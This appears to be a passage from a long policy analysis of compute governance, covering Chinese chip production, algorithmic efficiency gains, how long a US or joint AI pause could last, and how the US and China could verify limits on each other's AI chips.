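Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Like Ansari, they argue that outsiders can detect large data centres and that governments can count chips and withhold them. They add that only a few companies can make the chips, so a government has few companies to watch.

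Algorithms and data, the other ingredients of AI, are much harder to control than chips because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects that can't be downloaded, and while one company is using a chip's computing power, no one else can.

A government that controls the chip supply can deny people chips, attach conditions to the chips it lets them have, or monitor where chips are and what they do. A Chinese chip industry affects each of these differently.

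| Use | Example | Effect of a Chinese chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | The US ban on selling Blackwells to China | Weakens as Huawei's output grows |
| Attaching conditions | The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies | Still works on American chips, as long as buyers have no good alternative |
| Monitoring chips | A register of AI chips and their locations | Still possible, but Beijing has to take part |

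Conditions on access to chips can be specific. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask for the results of a safety audit before renting out large amounts of computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI safety advocates want chips to carry tags that reveal their location and use, which would also make smuggling harder. Buyers will accept such terms if an American chip with conditions is better than a Chinese chip without them. Huawei can't meet demand in China today, so few foreign buyers can choose a Chinese chip, but more could in the 2030s.

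Monitoring could remain feasible the longest, because SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic dies and CXMT most of its HBM, so inspectors would have only a few more factories to watch. The difficulty is political, since Washington can't send inspectors to factories in China without Beijing's permission.

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would give it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, leaving the United States with fewer sales to attach conditions to. Controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they keep China's production small and in few hands.

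### A small share can be a large amount

In a race, each side's position depends on how much computing power it has relative to the other. If Nvidia doubles its output and Huawei doesn't, China falls further behind. But if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, success depends on whether the chips outside anyone's control are enough for one training run, regardless of Nvidia's output.

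Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of a leading training run at 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's, but

880,000 / 100,000 = 8.8

so it would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100s. At a third of its peak speed, one such cluster could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs so far have probably exceeded 10^26.

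Huawei's customers use most of these chips to run models for users, and Huawei's software still makes large training runs difficult. The calculation shows what the chips could do if the government gathered them in one place and got the software to work.

It also shows how thorough monitoring would have to be. If inspectors accounted for 95% of China's 2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 5% would be another 100,000. As production grows, the tolerable gap shrinks as a percentage. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, and 100,000 would be less than 1% of that year's output.

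The same problem exists outside China. Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let foreigners count the ones in their military data centres.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written proposals for halting dangerous AI development. He asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided they had to. He imagines an international ban on training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. To enforce it, governments would move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

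He then lists what could make this plan fail and rates how hard each failure would be to reverse. These are the ratings most relevant to chips:

| What could go wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| They can't track the chips that already exist | Difficult |
| They can't track new chip production | Difficult |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Developers learn to train large models across many small clusters | Difficult |
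| Algorithms keep getting more efficient | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Countries refuse international inspections | Reversible |

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early. That advice is easier to accept for light measures, such as keeping records of who buys chips, than for burdensome ones.

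Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. New chips come from a few factories, while smuggled chips may have no sales records at all. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips. These would be a serious problem for any ban, even if Beijing agreed to it and wanted to comply.

Distributed training would make small clusters matter too. Today, developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. If they could train it just as well across many sites with slow connections, each site might be too small to monitor. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though Barnett thinks a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks. AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed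 training.

Chips are an even weaker point of control once a dangerous model exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, so eight Ascend 910Cs, with 128 GB of memory each, can hold one. The developer of a dangerous model also can't prove to another country that it has deleted every copy.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the models spread without any transfer of chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports Kimi K3's results in the British and American cyber tests. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. But export controls can no longer take Kimi K3 away from anyone who has downloaded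 it.

### The same model needs fewer chips each year

Suppose it takes N chips to train a model today, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run of the same length takes

N / r^t

chips. If N is 100,000 and r is 3, about 1,200 H100s are enough after four years. If r is 60, about 28 are enough after two years.

Barnett takes these two rates from the range of published estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same level of capability at different times and finds yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper uses little data and calls the method "quite unreliable".

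The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. The last column uses 750 H100s because that is roughly the limit in the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

| Yearly efficiency gain | H100s needed after 2 years | After 4 years | Years until 750 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25,000 | 6,250 | 7.1 |
| 3-fold | 11,100 | 1,200 | 4.5 |
| 6-fold | 2,800 | 77 | 2.7 |
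| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 28 | Less than 1 | 1.2 |

The lower rates are probably a better guide for small clusters. A widely cited estimate for 2012 to 2023 is 2.83-fold a year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of this gain came from using more computing power. It attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more in large training runs than in small ones, so someone with a small hidden cluster would benefit less than the average rate suggests. A limit on computing power might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to find out what works at scale.

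Even at threefold gains, a fixed compute threshold doesn't stay useful for long. Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations and has no formula for adjusting that number automatically. A growing number of ordinary models exceed the threshold as companies use more computing power, while better algorithms let increasingly capable models stay under it.

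Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch many more people. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. A cluster of 1,200 H100s is still a large investment, but many companies and universities could afford one of 77. Some dangerous models may never have needed a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and a similar model might help someone design a pathogen.

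How quickly this undermines chip controls depends on what makes a model dangerous. The most capable models will probably still need huge clusters, so governments can regulate the few companies that build them. If a model is dangerous only when it is better than what defenders have, controlling the most capable models may be enough. But if anyone with a model at a certain level can cause a catastrophe, the existence of better models doesn't help much.

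The tools for stricter control may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in, tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. If the compute needed for a given training run fell threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 H100s today would need only about 240 in 2032 and 15 in 2034. By then China might also be making most of its own chips, and it would have to agree to install the meters.

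### How long could the United States pause?

The American lead can also let American companies slow down to work on safety without falling behind China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, export controls have helped give American companies a seven-month lead. The simplest estimate is that they could stop for as long as Chinese models trail, or about six to eight months.

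Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that they could stop for longer. Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones, and they would have less and less left to learn as they caught up with a leader that had stopped. In his model, the follower advances through its own research and by closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If it was keeping pace with the leader before the pause, then

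time to catch up / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the progress it gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes on its own. If 80% of its progress comes from the leader, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A six-month lead then allows a pause of 12 months.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Possible pause with a 6-month lead | With an 8-month lead |
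|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 12 months | 16 months |

The 12 months are an assumption, though. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 80% from them. Evidence that Chinese companies distil American models makes a large share plausible, but nobody has measured the share.

Better Chinese hardware would shrink this room even if Chinese models stayed six months behind. In Gan's model, the leader relies entirely on its own research, and a follower with as much computing power catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A six-month lead could therefore give more room in 2026 than in 2038. Chip controls and better security both help preserve the lead. Cutting either the follower's own research or what it learns from the leader by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the time it needs to catch up.

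Selling China more chips would shrink America's lead. Astral Codex Ten cites a calculation that one export plan discussed in 2025 would have cut America's advantage in newly added computing power from 10–30 times to about 2 times. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a twofold advantage is a lead of only about three months.

The leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's example, it normally spends half of its computing power on research, but it could cut that to less than 1% and stay ahead because the follower's research is so much slower. It would then have almost no time to react if it had misjudged the follower.

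A country that slows down alone can even increase the danger. In the same example, a limit on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance that either country causes one from 80% to 97%. The follower, which does less safety research, catches up just when the models are most dangerous. These probabilities come from a scenario that Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

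### Would China wait?

The main 2026 proposals to slow AI development assume that China would slow down too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's Plan A, released in July, recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" AI-driven research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that China would have to sign.

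Plan A couldn't work without China. In Gan's summary, it has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. A five-year pause is several times longer than any lead the United States is likely to have. During those years, China might also have its own EUV machines and as many chips as the United States, in which case the United States could no longer enforce the pause by withholding chips.

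A joint pause also gets less stable over time. Both countries stop improving their models, but if they keep installing chips, either one could restart in secret and advance faster than before. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, that point would come after 11 months. Gan chose the costs and benefits behind these dates, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the example suggests that a long pause should also limit new chips.

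One objection to an American pause is that Chinese companies would keep going, since they are behind and a pause would be their best chance to catch up. In Gan's model, without monitoring, each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does. This is a strong argument against a long American pause that relies on Chinese goodwill, but a weaker one against an agreement with inspections, under which the United States could restart if it caught China cheating.

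Astral Codex Ten notes that China is also debating whether it can prioritize safety without losing to the United States, and suggests that American caution could strengthen the Chinese officials who want to put safety first. But Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the two countries aren't really in a race, or at least not in one worth running.

A short pause would test the objection. If American companies stopped for three months, they would probably still be ahead afterward. The models that Chinese companies released in the meantime would give some idea of whether those companies had slowed down, though they could still be training better ones in secret.

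## Could China and the United States verify limits on each other's chips?

China and the United States could probably verify limits on each other's large data centres and chip factories if each let the other's inspectors in. Small groups of hidden chips would be much harder to find, and nobody has yet built a trustworthy meter that records what a chip does when no inspector is there. Neither government has proposed such limits. Their talks on AI, which began in September 2026, have mostly been about warning each other of accidents.

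### What inspectors would check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Under such an agreement, inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory to a monitored data centre, and make sure nobody uses monitored chips for banned training runs. The table shows how many of the proposals include each main method.

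| What inspectors check | Method | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Satellite images | 6 |
| Existing chips | Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| New chips | Register of where chips are | 7 |
| New chips | Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| New chips | Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
| Use | Inspectors in data centres | 7 |
| Use | Monitoring devices on the chip | 4 |
| Use | Moving chips into monitored data centres | 1 |

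If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Only three of the proposals include factory inspections, which matter much more when a country makes its own chips.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would first declare its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would then search for anything it had left out.

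Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, without any cooperation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and relied on public sources, so inspectors who could read electricity bills and sales records should do much better.

Large data centres are easy to recognise from above by their cooling equipment. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion. Huawei's chips should be easier to find because they need more power for the same work. At the 3.8 kW per H100-equivalent calculated earlier for the Ascend 950PR,

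10,000 kW / 3.8 kW ≈ 2,600

so a site would reach 10 MW with only about 2,600 H100-equivalents.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, so hidden sites can be smaller. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do.

Beijing could order the owners of smuggled chips to declare them. But a list of those chips would also help American prosecutors find the smugglers, so Washington might have to promise not to use it for that.

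### Following new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip today because so few companies can make one. Inspectors would follow each chip through manufacturing, testing and packaging until someone installed it in a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

The companies they name, such as TSMC and ASML, are all outside China. To track Ascend chips, inspectors would also need access to SMIC's logic factories, the memory factories of CXMT and XMC, and packaging firms such as JCET. Since it isn't clear who owns Huawei's new factories, an agreement should probably list factories by location rather than by company. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory infeasible today and probably for some years, because AI chips require such large and complicated plants.

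### A worked example

Tracking declared chips can't show whether a factory has also made undeclared ones. To check that, inspectors would compare the number of finished chips with the amount of material the factory used.

Suppose that SMIC declares 43,200 wafers in one year for the Ascend 950. That is 3,600 a month, as estimated earlier for 2026. Each wafer holds about 140 dies, 35% of them work, and each chip needs two:

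43,200 × 140 × 0.35 / 2 ≈ 1.06 million chips

Suppose also that CXMT and XMC declare 960,000 working HBM stacks and that Huawei has no others. Each Ascend 950DT needs four:

960,000 / 4 = 240,000 chips

Huawei could then have made at most 1.06 million Ascend 950s, including at most 240,000 of the 950DT, the version meant for training. The rest would have to be 950PRs, which use slower memory. An agreement mainly about training could therefore focus on counting HBM.

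The real number of chips would be lower, because some packages fail. If one in five failed, Huawei would finish about 850,000 chips, and inspectors could ask to see the 210,000 failed packages.

The yield is the least certain number here. SMIC doesn't publish it, and if it were 20%, as TrendForce reported, the ceiling would drop from 1.06 million chips to about 600,000. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on published data. SMIC would have to let foreigners see the results of the tests that show which dies work, which are among its most closely guarded numbers.

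Timing complicates the account too. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, so at 3,600 wafers a month, material for around 700,000 unfinished chips would always be in production. Inspectors would have to compare each month's chips with the wafers SMIC started eight months earlier. Otherwise, chips would seem to be missing whenever production was growing.

Even a fairly accurate account would leave room for doubt. If inspectors were wrong by 10% about Huawei's expected output for 2026,

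0.10 × 880,000 = 88,000 H100-equivalents

would be unaccounted for. That is close to the 100,000 chips at the top of Barnett's range for a leading training run.

The missing chips might not exist, since an honest mistake about yields would produce the same gap. Satellites could help determine whether they do. If 88,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 950PRs were in one place, the site would draw about 330 MW, more than thirty times as much as the smallest site satellites can reliably find.

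China would have the same problem on a larger scale. Ten percent of Nvidia's expected 2026 output is 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. As production grows, both countries would have to rely more on counting individual chips and less on estimates.

### Watching how chips are used

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use, and the table shows the five monitoring methods. "Ready" means prototypes or working systems exist. "Near-term" means the method still needs engineering but no basic research. "Research" means nobody has a working prototype.

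| Method | How it works | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Bills show which chips a customer used and for how long | Ready |
| Power monitoring | Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily | Ready for finding large sites, near-term for recognising AI |
| Workload classification | Software recognises training from a cluster's power, network and memory use | Ready if the owner cooperates, otherwise near-term |
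| Customer identity checks | Cloud companies find out who is renting their chips and why | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Research |

In tests, workload classification software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that accuracy, it would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 jobs a data centre ran, so an alarm would be a reason to ask questions but poor evidence of cheating on its own.

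On-chip metering could replace many of the inspectors. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The circuits hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the owner needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the circuits would add less than 0.5%. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors all the data going in and out of the AI chip. The H100 already has counters for its operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia didn't build them for inspectors to rely on. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty most needs, including on-chip metering, are the least developed.

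He also argues that inspectors should accept hardware that can be tampered with, as long as tampering leaves traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this standard in its nuclear inspections.

Metering would be even harder in an agreement with China, because the safeguards Nvidia builds into its chips wouldn't cover Ascend chips. Huawei would have to add its own, and each country's inspectors would have to trust a design from the other country's company. The two countries could avoid much of this problem by measuring power and network traffic outside the chip, with equipment that both had examined. Koopmanschap and Barten think such measurements might work even for chips with no security features, though they aren't sure this covers every case.

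They expect that limits at a declared site could be verified with a combination of inspectors and cameras on the premises, monitoring both on the chips and outside them, and reruns of some declared training jobs to check that the results match. Some of the on-chip methods don't exist yet, but the operator could cut power to the whole building if doubts remained.

### One complete design

Scher and colleagues combined these pieces in a draft international agreement in 2025. Barnett based his plan for restraining AI on that draft, including its ban on large training runs, its monitoring of data centres and its tracking of new chips. Under the draft, countries would also limit chip production, control exports of chipmaking machines, and shut any factory they can't track.

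The draft relies on the methods just described for verification inside the data centres. Inspectors may also visit other sites if they suspect a violation. If no one can verify what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

The draft's restrictions on research into more efficient training may be its most intrusive part. Barnett suggests that inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed, because so few people can advance the frontier.

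People could keep using existing AI models, since the draft treats them as safe enough. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model anyway, inspectors would also have to watch the small clusters that could run it.

Of the eight proposals, only this one would gather chips into monitored data centres. That would make the agreement much easier to check, because people could do the monitoring that the unfinished meters can't. The number of sites could be manageable. China's 2 million H100-equivalents would fill about 25 data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger, and the roughly 12 million in the United States would fill 11 the size of Colossus 2. The chips are now spread across many more sites, and moving them would be expensive. Both governments would also have to decide what to do about chips at military sites.

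The draft agreement is written for governments that think further AI progress could be catastrophic. A looser agreement, such as a cap on new chips, would need the checks on chip production but much less supervision of what each chip does.

### Would a Chinese chip industry help or hurt?

A Chinese chip industry could make an agreement easier to negotiate because both countries would have something to limit. Today it is hard to find terms that both would accept. If each country were allowed to make 1 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei could continue with its plans, but Nvidia would have to cut its output by about 96%. If each had to cut production by the same percentage, the United States would keep its large lead. The closer the two countries are in production, the easier it is to find a limit that would burden both about equally.

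Beijing might also be less suspicious of monitoring if the chips were Chinese. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors that would let someone track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied that they did. If China used its own chips and helped design the monitoring equipment, it would have less reason to see inspections as an American tool.

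China's chip factories would add perhaps one or two dozen important sites to monitor, and inspectors could visit all of them if Beijing agreed. That partly answers Barnett's warning that new chips become much harder to track as production spreads to more places.

Losing leverage over China seems the bigger problem. The United States and its allies can offer China chips and chipmaking machines in return for inspections, and stop deliveries if China breaks the rules. If China made all of these itself, it could leave the agreement and keep producing chips.

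Some of that leverage may already be gone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Better chips, HBM or access to ASML's machines would tempt China more, but to offer them Washington would have to give up the controls that have slowed Huawei the most.

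The best time for an agreement might therefore be around 2030, if China makes enough chips by then to have something to give up but still depends on foreign machines. This is a rough judgement, and it assumes that dangerous AI doesn't arrive first.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require a simpler kind of monitoring for the chips it sells abroad. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they had credible information that someone had diverted their chips.

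Like the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act is set to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. If that deadline survives and the defence bill becomes law on December 31, 2026, the requirement would start by the end of 2027.

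The department could choose between several mechanisms, including inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals. With location signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × t / 2 = 100 × t km

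away. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 500 km from it and can't be in China. The method is good at showing which country a chip is in, but not which building.

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. She would prefer random ones, as in nuclear inspections, and thinks a year is too long to wait.

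Nvidia evidently thinks at least some tracking is practical, despite doubts from its industry. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. On November 30, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US auditors where the chips are, Eastland reports.

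The act would be of limited use for an agreement with China. It covers only chips sent abroad, so Beijing would learn nothing about the much larger number in the United States, and it doesn't cover Ascend chips. Beijing might also conclude from the tracker requirement that its suspicions were right. But the act would give engineers and auditors practice at tracking millions of chips.

### What the two governments are discussing

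In September 2026, China and the United States held their first official talks on AI under their current trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes it as a dialogue on AI.

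Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the September talks, and the next round was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It isn't clear whether that meeting went ahead.

Chips don't seem to be on the agenda for the November US-China AI talks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, predicted that the talks would cover how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report, and how to involve more countries. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report an incident, which would require a way to detect unreported incidents. Bessent added the testing of models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

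Even the incident channel needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other, and they would probably need technical staff to do this.

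According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Neither government has explained how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Limits on chips would be much easier to check, since inspectors can count chips.

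Both governments have reasons to avoid going further. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent wants American labs to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve for now, partly because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
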